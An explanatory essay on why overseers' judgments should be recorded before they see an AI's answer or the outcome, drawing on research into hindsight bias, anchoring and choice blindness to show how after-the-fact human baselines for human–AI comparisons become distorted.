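# Preregistering Overseer Judgments for Fair Comparisons Between Humans and AI

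## What a human baseline is and how it becomes contaminated

A human baseline is the record of human decisions against which people compare an AI system's decisions. Anyone who claims that a system matches radiologists, or makes fewer mistakes than the staff who used to do the job, needs a human baseline to support the claim. The record of the AI's decisions is usually easy to find because software logs its output. The human record often does not exist until somebody asks for it, and by then the people asked may already know what the AI answered and how the case turned out.

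Preregistration, a remedy from science, means writing down and dating a judgment before getting information that could change it. Researchers do this with their hypotheses and analysis plans, usually in a time-stamped document, as *Preregistration in diverse contexts* describes. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* recommends the practice to guard against forgetting and hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it. An overseer, a person responsible for checking, approving or correcting an AI system's decisions, could preregister their judgment of each case.

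Suppose an insurer uses an AI to approve or refuse claims, and it refuses a claim for water damage. Months later, the insurer wants to know how the AI compares with its staff, so a manager gives a claims officer the file, with the AI's refusal on the first page, and asks what they would have done. The officer reads the file and says, "I would have refused that one too." The manager records that the human and the AI agreed.

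The officer may be sincere and even right. But the comparison depends on what this officer would have decided in spring with no AI answer attached. Nobody recorded that, and the officer can't remember it because they never decided the claim.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses D(0) for the decision a person makes on a case without the AI's recommendation, and D(1) for the decision the same person makes on that case with it. Each case is decided either with or without the recommendation, so an observer sees at most one of the two. For the water-damage claim, the insurer has neither. The officer's later answer is a third quantity, R, which the manager has used in place of D(0). Contamination is any shift in the human baseline caused by knowing the AI's answer or the outcome. It moves R away from D(0) by an amount that can't be determined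 from R alone.

Asking a different officer who has never seen the file would avoid that problem, but the baseline would depend on which officer was asked. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) recounts an audit in which an insurance company's claims adjusters priced identical claims, and their payouts differed by a median of 43%. Executives in a separate survey had expected expert judgments to vary by about 10%. Yes-or-no decisions may well vary less than payout amounts.

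### Three kinds of human evidence

Human evidence about an AI's decisions differs mainly in when it was collected. An independent call is a decision a person makes on a case without AI help, before seeing the AI's answer or the outcome. The insurer would have had one if the officer had opened the claim in spring, with the refusal hidden, and marked it "approve" or "refuse". An exposed call is a decision a person makes after seeing the AI's answer, as on an ordinary sign-off screen. A retrospective report is a person's later statement of what they decided, or would have decided, without the AI, such as "I would have refused that one too."

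An organisation can collect independent calls while the AI is still running. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that an organisation can deploy a tool silently, so that the tool runs on the case and the system stores its recommendation, but the person deciding never sees it. The same case then yields both an AI answer and an independent call.

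Their main concern is that people who have worked with an algorithm for a while may decide differently even when it is off. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect", which compares what happens when someone loses the tool after having it on every earlier case with what happens when someone never had it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour under repeated exposure. An officer who has used the AI for two years can still judge a new claim independently, but that judgment is evidence about an officer with that history and should not stand in for the workforce the insurer had before it introduced the AI.

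### Which questions each kind can answer

We need different data to answer three similar-sounding questions: whether the AI is better than the officer, whether the officer adds anything to the AI, and whether the officer would have caught the error.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi, et al., 2026) describes a study similar to the insurance case. In it, 66 law students checked real debt-collection files from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant never responds, so errors in the file easily slip through. The researchers randomly assigned students to work alone or with recommendations and cited passages from an assistant built on GPT-4.1. They scored both groups, and the assistant by itself, against labels from three trained annotators per case.

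| Requirement | Unaided reviewers | AI alone | Aided reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

We can judge whether the AI is better than the person by comparing the first two columns, which hold the person's independent calls and the AI's answers on the same cases. Here the AI was ahead on every requirement. The comparison also needs a standard of correctness that is independent of both, which an insurer may struggle to find. If a customer never appeals a refused claim, no one rules on whether the refusal was correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues had the same problem with bail, because a court that demands cash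 bail does not learn how the defendant would have behaved if released without it.

Comparing the last two columns shows whether the person adds anything, and that comparison requires exposed calls. Aided reviewers beat the AI by one to three points on six of seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not find the advantage statistically significant. Independent calls could not have shown whether reviewers add anything, because someone less accurate than the AI overall may still correct some of its mistakes, or may overrule it where it was right.

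For the third question, only the AI's errors matter, and exposed calls can be badly misleading about those. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying, and took the plurality answer of three raters. On the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who saw up to three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. An auditor with only the exposed calls would conclude that people catch about one error in five, when people working alone caught more than one in three. Overall accuracy would not reveal this difference. It was almost the same in both conditions (62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the candidates) because the aided raters did better where the model was correct.

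Shi and colleagues ran the two conditions as separate online studies and could not show that they had assigned participants at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. In the court study, where assignment was random, aided reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they also accepted a few where unaided reviewers reached the right answer. The aided reviewers had cited passages to check, which may be why they did better.

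A retrospective report is evidence of what the officer now believes, and on its own it answers none of the three questions. Such a belief can be far from the truth, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found when it asked software developers the same sort of question about work without AI and also measured the answer. In its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. Afterwards they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when it was allowed.

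The slowdown is uncertain. A reanalysis, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), found that a method suited to so small a group gives an interval that just includes zero. The tools are also long out of date, and estimates from newer METR data (2026) lean towards a speed-up, with wide uncertainty. But even if the true effect in the first trial was zero, the developers' estimate of a 20% speed-up was much too high. In a later survey report, METR (2026) cites the gap of about 40 percentage points as a reason to doubt people's answers to counterfactual questions about AI. The developers were estimating average speed over many tasks, so that figure shouldn't be applied to a yes-or-no judgment on one claim, although the officer's sentence rests on the same kind of guess.

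### Two sources of contamination

Someone looking back at a claim may know the outcome, the AI's answer, or both. Distinguishing the two is useful because they can shift that person's judgment in opposite directions.

Suppose the officer, judging alone in spring, would have approved the water-damage claim. Seeing the AI's refusal on the first page now makes the officer more likely to refuse it. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a number or answer someone has already seen influences their next judgment. If the officer does refuse, the insurer records an agreement that would not have existed without the AI's answer, and the officer appears to share the AI's mistake.

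Now suppose the customer appealed and won, and the officer has heard about it. Hindsight bias then works the other way and makes the refusal look obviously wrong, so the officer says, "I would have paid that." That happens to be true. But another officer, who would have refused in spring, would be biased in the same way and get credit for catching an error they would have made themselves.

With both facts on file, the officer's reported judgment could go either way, depending on which influence is stronger. If the appeal had failed, both would have pushed towards "refuse", and the officer would have looked more accurate, and more in agreement with the AI, than they were. So the error does not average out over many claims, and no fixed correction can remove it, because it changes with how often the AI was right and what the officer had heard. Hiding the AI's answer but leaving the appeal letter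 in the file removes only one of the two influences.

There is experimental evidence that both an algorithm's recommendation and a known outcome can pull people's reported judgments towards them. In the Wisconsin bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where it was hidden and 24.5% of the 948 where it was shown. Using the cases where it was shown as the baseline would understate the judge's disagreement with the algorithm by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people's recalled expectations moved towards what had happened, even though they rated the outcome as less foreseeable than before.

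### How AI evaluations collect human baselines now

Most published human baselines come from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that researchers give to models and sometimes to people. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 baselines using a framework they built from a meta-review of research on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about whether humans or models perform better, including claims of "super-human" performance. They published the framework as a reporting checklist for human baseline studies.

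In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later measured the documentation problem in one field by reviewing 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline. More than a quarter of the 101 gave a human score without saying how many people had produced it, and only one stated a time limit. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues say, but a reader has no way to tell.

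They then showed why this matters by testing people on the same 960 items under different conditions. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question scored 66.9%. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 81.0%, and on one benchmark the gap between conditions reached 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second, although the models had not changed. An insurer could get a similar swing by giving its officers two minutes per file instead of twenty.

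Reporting standards now try to make such details explicit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, their results, and any differences from the AI's test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard and found that many of the recommended details were given inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI, and using a representative sample of educated adults. Such a sample suits a general test of intelligence, but for the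 insurer the relevant humans are claims officers.

Researchers disagree on whether participants may use AI. *AwarenessBench* (2026) barred its 36 participants from using chatbots and search engines. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 424 participants consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. The second paper also calls its participants' answers a "human baseline", but they do not count as independent judgments, and a reader who missed the one line of the instructions that allowed AI would assume the participants worked unaided.

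Researchers can also mislabel ratings after collecting them. Shi and colleagues had some older ratings with no record of whether the rater had help, and their system labeled these as unaided by default. On one dataset, this increased the unaided panel to about seven answers per question, compared with three for the aided panels. Larger panels vote more accurately, so unaided people looked stronger than they were, by enough to reverse the apparent effect of assistance. The team found the mistake, set the old ratings aside, and described the problem in an appendix as one that others could encounter.

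Unaided work is also getting harder to obtain. In METR's follow-up trial of 57 developers, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to "AI disallowed". The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so the unaided times METR did collect no longer represent the developers' ordinary work.

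## How knowing the outcome distorts reports of past decisions

An organisation that has no independent judgments on file has to ask people afterwards what they decided or what they would have decided. Psychologists who study hindsight bias ask the same two questions, in what they call the memory design and the hypothetical design.

*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) explains the memory and hypothetical designs with a question about the number of keys on a piano. In the memory design, someone guesses 50, later learns that the answer is 88, and then tries to recall the guess. They might say 80. In the hypothetical design, the person learns the answer at the start and then says what they would have guessed without knowing it. They might also say 80, although people who don't know the answer guess around 50.

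Any question put to an overseer after the fact uses either the hypothetical design or the memory design. Asking the claims officer "What would you have done?" about the water-damage claim uses the hypothetical design, because the officer never decided that claim. If the officer had looked at the claim in spring and made up their mind without writing anything down, asking "What did you decide?" would use the memory design.

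In the memory design, a researcher who kept a copy of the original judgment can measure how much the recalled version differs from it. In the hypothetical design there is no original judgment, so researchers compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. The insurer can't make either comparison because it has no copy of an original judgment and no second group.

### Measuring the shift

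Suppose the officer estimated in spring that the repairs would cost $40,000, and the final bill was $80,000. In autumn, the officer remembers having estimated $50,000. The usual measure of hindsight bias is

shift = (recalled − original) / (truth − original)

which here, in thousands, is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. The officer's memory has moved a quarter of the way to the truth. A shift of 0 means perfect recall, 1 means that the officer gives the true figure as their own estimate, and a negative number means that the memory moved the other way. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, use this formula as a percentage and credit it to Hell and colleagues. They tested 194 people and found the bias in every age group.

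A shift on one question is weak evidence of bias, because people also misremember at random. Researchers add control questions whose answers participants never learn, and subtract the average shift on those. If the average shift is 0.25 on questions whose answers participants learn and 0.05 on control questions, the bias is 0.20. The measure can be misleadingly large when the original estimate was nearly right. If the original estimate was 79, the true answer is 80 and the participant recalls 83, the shift is (83 − 79) / (80 − 79) = 4.

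The formula is mostly unusable for yes-or-no decisions, because the denominator is zero when the original call was right and the shift can only be 0 or 1 when it was wrong. An auditor instead has to count how often people report their wrong calls as right and their right calls as wrong, and both counts require a record of the original calls.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on the bias began in the 1970s. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of four unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each event had four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description, while others also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened. For most of these students, the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been,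 given the description.

Among English-speaking students, those who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who believed in a Gurkha victory, which never happened, gave it 38%, compared with 21% among those who had read no ending. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the estimate was higher among students who had read that the outcome happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. Those who thought the British had won rated the line that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as far more relevant than the others did. An officer who knows that an appeal succeeded may likewise judge the relevance of facts in the claim file differently.

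In his next experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 other students the same descriptions with an outcome attached and told them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". This is very close to what the manager asked the claims officer. The instruction barely helped. The students rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than did students who had not known it. The gap had been 10.8 points in the earlier experiment, which did not include the instruction, and the difference was not statistically significant.

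The effect was uneven, though. The estimate rose for 13 of the 16 reported outcomes, and for the British victory it rose by less than half a point. Fischhoff's uninformed students also came from the first experiment, and some attended a different university, so differences between the groups of students may explain part of the gap.

In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Students who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than students who did not. The insurer would therefore learn little by asking an officer who has heard about the appeal what the rest of the team would have decided.

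Fischhoff also describes a study with Ruth Beyth that used the memory design. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. The probabilities they recalled were higher than their original estimates for events they believed had happened, and lower for events that had not.

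### Forgetting and reconstruction

Fischhoff suggested that as soon as people hear an outcome, they absorb it into everything else they know about the case, usually without noticing. Later researchers broke the process into steps. People first try to recall their earlier judgment, and they report it correctly if they can. Otherwise, they work out what they probably thought from what they know now, including the outcome.

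Pohl, Bayen and colleagues (2018), in *Age Differences in Processes Underlying Hindsight Bias*, use a model that gives a probability to each step in recalling an earlier judgment. Let r be the chance that someone who knows the truth still retrieves their original judgment, and b the chance that the truth biases their reconstruction when they can't. Hindsight distorts (1 − r) × b of their answers. With invented values of r = 0.4 and b = 0.5, that would be 30%.

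Knowing the truth could also make the original judgment harder to retrieve, or lead people to mistake the true answer for their own. In young adults, according to Pohl and colleagues, these two effects contribute little, if anything, and almost all of the bias comes from reconstruction. The shift measure combines all three, so it can't show which of them caused a shift.

In their own experiment, Pohl and colleagues found more bias when the true answer was printed on the recall sheet and visible on a screen than when the experimenter only read it aloud. The insurer should therefore remove the appeal letter from the file before asking the officer anything, although that won't help if the officer remembers the result.

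Knowing an outcome can also make people underestimate how predictable it was. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read about a battle that the better-disciplined side had lost. The participants overestimated how likely uninformed readers were to expect the other result. A claims officer can likewise say that nobody could have seen the successful appeal coming. The same review cites evidence that hindsight bias disappears when people learn that the "correct" answer they saw was false.

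### Decisions made two minutes earlier

Months may pass between a claim and an audit, so an insurer might hope to avoid the problem by asking sooner. In *I would not have done that* (2026), Sawa, Cremer and colleagues tested people's memory for decisions made only minutes before. Their three online experiments had 500 participants in total and rewarded accurate recall.

In the first experiment, 300 people searched a six-by-six grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for every white square they touched. After four rounds, the researchers showed them where the black squares were in round 1 and asked them to repeat their guesses from that round in the same order, including mistakes. Participants earned $2 if they succeeded and $1 if they came close, and they had to pass a check that they understood the task. On average, they touched 13.78 white squares in round 1 but 8.61 in the replay.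 The median time between round 1 and the replay was two minutes and 13 seconds.

Participants might have touched fewer white squares in the replay because they wanted to finish quickly, so the researchers asked another 49 people to say how many misses they remembered before the replay. Those people remembered 7.29 misses on average but had made 12.49. In the main experiment, 60% of participants said they had touched fewer white squares in the replay than in the game, but those who believed they had matched their original number also fell short, by 4.91 squares on average.

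Sawa and colleagues designed this experiment to test a different prediction, which failed. For half of the participants, the boards after round 1 were all symmetrical, and these people learned to use the symmetry. The researchers expected them to replay round 1 as if they had known the rule from the start. Participants who had learned the rule recalled 8.33 misses and those who had never seen it recalled 8.89, but the difference was not significant. The main result also has a simpler explanation. Good players touch fewer squares, so anyone who forgets some of their touches will seem to have played better.

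The other two experiments avoided that problem by making right and wrong choices take the same single click. On each trial, participants chose one of three boxes, each labelled with a word and the number of items inside. One box held gems, which were worth points, and the other two held worthless stones. Participants had to discover for themselves that one of the three positions never held gems. After 60 trials (50 in the third experiment) they saw all the boxes again and tried to repeat their choices. In the third experiment, the researchers first explained the rule and marked the winning box in green.

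| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All choices recalled correctly | 66% | 65% |
| Right choices recalled correctly | 70% | 69% |
| Wrong choices recalled correctly | 63% | 62% |
| Chose the position without gems, while playing | 25% | 28% |
| Chose the position without gems, while recalling | 24% | 26% |
| Chose the position without gems, after forgetting a right choice (chance: 50%) | 40% | 38% |
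| Chose the higher number of the two remaining boxes, after forgetting (chance: 50%) | 65% | 66% |

In both experiments, people remembered their right choices about seven points better than their wrong ones. The last two rows of the table show which box people named when they misremembered their choice. They had two wrong boxes to pick from, so random guessing would have led them to name each half the time. Instead, they avoided the position that never held gems and preferred the higher number, as a sensible player choosing now would. Sawa and colleagues conclude that people combine what they remember with what they believe they would have done and what they would do if they decided again.

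In the second experiment, participants recalled avoiding the position without gems from the first trials, before they could have learned to. This difference was no longer significant in the third experiment, where participants could see the winning box. Sawa and colleagues suggest that people can partly correct for an outcome when they can see it. This seems to conflict with Pohl and colleagues' finding that a more visible answer increases the bias, though the two tasks were quite different.

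Participants were more confident when they recalled correctly (an average rating of 61) than when they did not (47). But among correct recollections, they were more confident about successes (64) than failures (59), so an insurer that kept only the reports its officers felt sure of would keep a disproportionate share of their successes.

A claims officer would probably remember more than two thirds of their decisions, because a flooded kitchen is more memorable than a word on a box. But for yes-or-no decisions, even ordinary forgetting changes the officer's apparent accuracy. Suppose an officer made 100 decisions, 80 of them right, forgot them at the rates in the second experiment, and reported the opposite of each one they forgot. In their report, 24 right decisions would become wrong and about seven wrong ones would become right, so their apparent accuracy would fall to 63%. If they instead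 misreported 5% of their right decisions and 30% of their wrong ones, it would rise to 82%. The insurer could not tell which had happened without the original decisions.

### Hindsight bias as a result of learning

Filling gaps in memory with current knowledge is often reasonable. In *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation* (2023), Gross, Kreis and colleagues argue that hindsight bias is a by-product of useful learning. In the usual procedure for producing this bias, people estimate quantities such as the populations of countries, see some true figures, and then try to recall their estimates. Gross and colleagues found that this procedure also taught people something they could apply to other items. They then showed that learning about other items can cause the bias even when people never see the true value of the one they judged.

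Hindsight bias seems to depend on learning something relevant. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021), in *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, tested 292 people on country populations. Those who saw relevant figures showed the bias. Another group, who saw the same numbers as people given direct feedback but thought the numbers were film budgets, did not show it.

Fischhoff made a related point in 1975. Someone who knows of four wars like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won, can reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances in such a war after hearing of another Gurkha victory. The new estimate may well be better than the old one, but they would be wrong to believe they had held it all along.

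Hiding the claim's outcome may therefore not be enough for the insurer. An officer who has since seen a dozen similar refusals overturned has learned something true about water damage, and may use it when asked what they would have done in spring. The failed prediction about symmetrical boards suggests that this doesn't always happen. But the risk also applies to officers who know nothing about the claim itself, and it grows with the time between the decision and the question.

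### How large the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found what they called a small correlation, .17, between knowing the outcome and the judgments people gave. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

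The two results are closer than they look, because a d of 0.39 corresponds to a correlation of about .19 when the groups are of equal size. If the judgments follow a bell curve, a d of this size means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. With no bias, that figure would be 50%.

Both teams found larger effects with almanac questions, such as the piano example. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects with real events and case histories, which are more like insurance claims. Their analysis also found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, and a refused claim is seldom neutral. The typical figure may therefore be too high for the insurer.

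Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found a clear effect (d = 0.60). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil, under a preregistered plan, and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not. Their exploratory analysis, which pooled all their comparisons, found d = 0.12, with an interval above zero. FORRT, an open-science group, lists another failed attempt, by Pinto (2024), in its replication record for Fischhoff's paper.

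These failures matter here because both the experiment and the manager's question to the officer use the hypothetical design. Too many other studies have found the bias for it to be an artifact of Fischhoff's materials. But its size varies between settings, which is another reason no fixed correction would work.

Hindsight bias can distort a comparison even when its average effect is small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that it might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar they were with the task and what they learned about the outcome. If it changed one decision in thirty, it could create or hide a gap as small as the one between the aided law students and the AI alone.

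Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might. Guilbault and colleagues likewise did not find that the bias was smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it.

Some evidence suggests that people can, on average, set aside their knowledge of an outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2023), participants first judged an outcome's probability with hindsight, then judged it again from the viewpoint of someone who did not know the outcome. Their average fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, a drop as large as the usual bias. Asking for both judgments may help people understand the question. But individual answers can still be wrong when the average is right, and the insurer needs the answer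 for a specific claim to find out whether the officer would have caught the error in it.

### What preregistration can correct

One argument for preregistration is that it protects researchers from hindsight bias. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek et al., 2017) lists this bias as one reason researchers mistake explanations they came up with after seeing the results for predictions. For years nobody had checked whether preregistration gives this protection.

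In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked 351 people presenting posters at scientific conferences how expected their results seemed now that they had them. These ratings had almost no correlation (−.01) with whether the study was preregistered. For a sample of this size, the 95% interval is about −.12 to .10, so a strong link is unlikely. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes Blank and colleagues as saying that the result surprised them too at first, and that researchers seem to have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

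The rating in this study measures how expected a result feels afterwards. To measure a shift in memory, a researcher would have to ask the presenters what they had predicted and compare their answers with a record from before the study. Feelings and memories can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, recalled expectations shifted by 7.2 points towards the outcome on average, while ratings of how foreseeable it had been fell by 12.6. The presenters also chose whether to preregister. Those who did may have been surer of their hypotheses, which would give them good reason to find their results more expected and could hide a protective effect of preregistration. On their project page, Blank and colleagues describe preregistration as "unrelated to hindsight bias", but a rating of expectedness can't support so broad a claim.

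Even if writing a prediction down doesn't change how people later see the result, a written record would still correct the comparison. If the officer's $40,000 estimate is on file, the insurer can use it and ignore the $50,000 that the officer remembers. The officer's memory has still shifted by 0.25, but the error no longer enters the human baseline. The insurer has D(0), the decision made without the AI, and no longer needs the later report R.

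The same is true of a locked call, which is an independent call stored so that any change after a known time would be noticed. If the officer locked "approve" in spring, the insurer can count that as a disagreement with the AI's refusal, even if the officer now sincerely remembers agreeing with it. The officer's memory is a poor check on the record, because people in experiments on "choice blindness" have defended choices they never made.

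A locked call preserves only what the officer entered. If they entered "approve" without a reason, any explanation they give after the appeal is a reconstruction, with the problems described above. Someone also has to compare the officer's later account with the record. People often skip this step with the public registries where researchers list their studies in advance. If no officer judged a claim before the outcome was known, the insurer can still only guess what its staff would have done.

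## How seeing the AI's answer changes what people say they would have decided

If the customer never appeals, the officer has no outcome to learn, so hindsight bias can't affect what they say about the claim. But the AI's refusal is still on the first page of the file, and seeing it can be enough to bias the human baseline.

For that to happen, the AI's answer has to move the officer's judgment (anchoring), and the officer has to misjudge how far it moved. Someone who knew exactly how much the AI had influenced them could correct for it. Suppose the officer, working alone, would have estimated the repairs at $40,000. The AI's estimate is $60,000, and after seeing it the officer says $50,000. When the manager asks what they would have said without the AI, the officer subtracts whatever they think the AI added. If they think it added $2,000, they report $48,000, and

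error in the report = actual influence − perceived influence = $10,000 − $2,000 = $8,000.

An officer who thinks the AI added nothing reports $50,000. One who distrusts the AI might overcorrect, subtract $15,000 and report $35,000. The manager sees only the final figure and can't tell these officers apart. Measuring the AI's actual influence requires either a judgment made before the officer saw its answer or a comparison group that never saw it, as in the Wisconsin bail trial.

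### Influence that people do not notice

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) recorded people's opinions before and after they read an AI's text. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a product for a friend, such as a camera or a dog leash. After reading the product description, half the participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, while the other half read the reviews first. All participants rated the product on five-point scales at each step. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so they knew which way each version should shift opinions.

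On average, an AI's summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in the summary's direction. The effect was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. An AI's refusal on the first page of a claim file is therefore in the position where the AI's text had the most effect in this experiment.

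Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. The reviews ranked best, at 1.33 on average, while the summaries averaged 2.36, about the same as the description. Wang and colleagues then checked whether people had given the higher rank to the source that had influenced them more. They had in about two thirds of cases. In another 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in only about 5% they made the opposite mistake.

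Two thirds is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the reviews usually did have more influence and someone who always named them would have scored about as well. People also tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them further, which is better evidence of insight, though the correlations were weak (.22 to .25 in size).

Another problem is that the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. A source can also be useful even if it ranks last of three, and people may call a summary unhelpful even when they know it swayed them. Still, the result undermines the assurance an insurer might take from an officer who says, "I don't pay much attention to the AI," because the officer may mean it and still have anchored on the refusal.

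People can also misjudge which features of a case influenced them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to choose which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. Across 750 choices, people preferred help with emails that took more effort to write, and urgency made no overall difference. Yet when participants ranked four factors by importance, urgency came first, narrowly ahead of effort.

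Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people gave at the time of each choice and in 66% of the accounts they gave afterwards. Lai and colleagues see this as over-reporting. But much of the increase could be because the later accounts covered 15 choices at once and mentioned almost three times as many themes. The ranking is better evidence. If the insurer asks officers why they agreed with the AI, the reasons they give may not be what influenced the decision.

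Anchored answers can do further damage when a company uses them to improve the AI. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common arrangement in which an AI grades some text, a person corrects the grades they disagree with, and the corrections go back to the AI as examples. A reviewer who has anchored on the AI's grade will leave some of its mistakes uncorrected, and the AI then learns those mistakes. Having people grade first avoids this, but it is slow, and graders interpret the criteria differently or revise them as they go.

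### Defending a choice one never made

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their stated choice for another. Researchers first showed it in 2005 with photographs of faces, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in preference annotation, where people compare pairs of AI responses so that developers can train models to produce the kind people prefer.

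Fifty online participants each chose the better response in 20 pairs. After each choice, the screen changed for 0.8 seconds. On half of the trials, a new page then showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. It did not show the other response or an "A" or "B" label that could have revealed the swap.

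Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91% pass. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all four of theirs, so 11 people account for every objection. Wu sorted the explanations by what they referred to:

| What the explanation contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
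| Details from the rejected response now on screen | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet. The participant defended it as "specific and accurate" because it mentioned the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

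The 42 explanations of this kind are the strongest evidence, because they give reasons that fit only the response the person had rejected. The 69 that described the original choice are harder to interpret. Those people evidently remembered something about what they had picked, and may have skimmed the new page or not bothered to complain. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore measures how often people said nothing, and the share who noticed nothing is probably lower.

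Many of the preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People notice more reversals when they care about the subject. In an earlier experiment on moral attitudes, participants caught between a third and a half of them. A claims officer who spent an hour on a flooded kitchen claim would probably be more likely to notice a reversal than someone comparing two paragraphs about Lucifer.

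Wu's participants did not see an AI recommendation before choosing, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly a recommendation would anchor people. It is relevant when an organisation asks people to confirm a record of their own decisions. Suppose the insurer's software fills in "officer's decision: refuse" by copying the AI's answer, and the officer later reviews the entry and adds a sensible reason. The insurer would then have a signed explanation for a decision the officer may never have made.

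### What developers believed about their own speed

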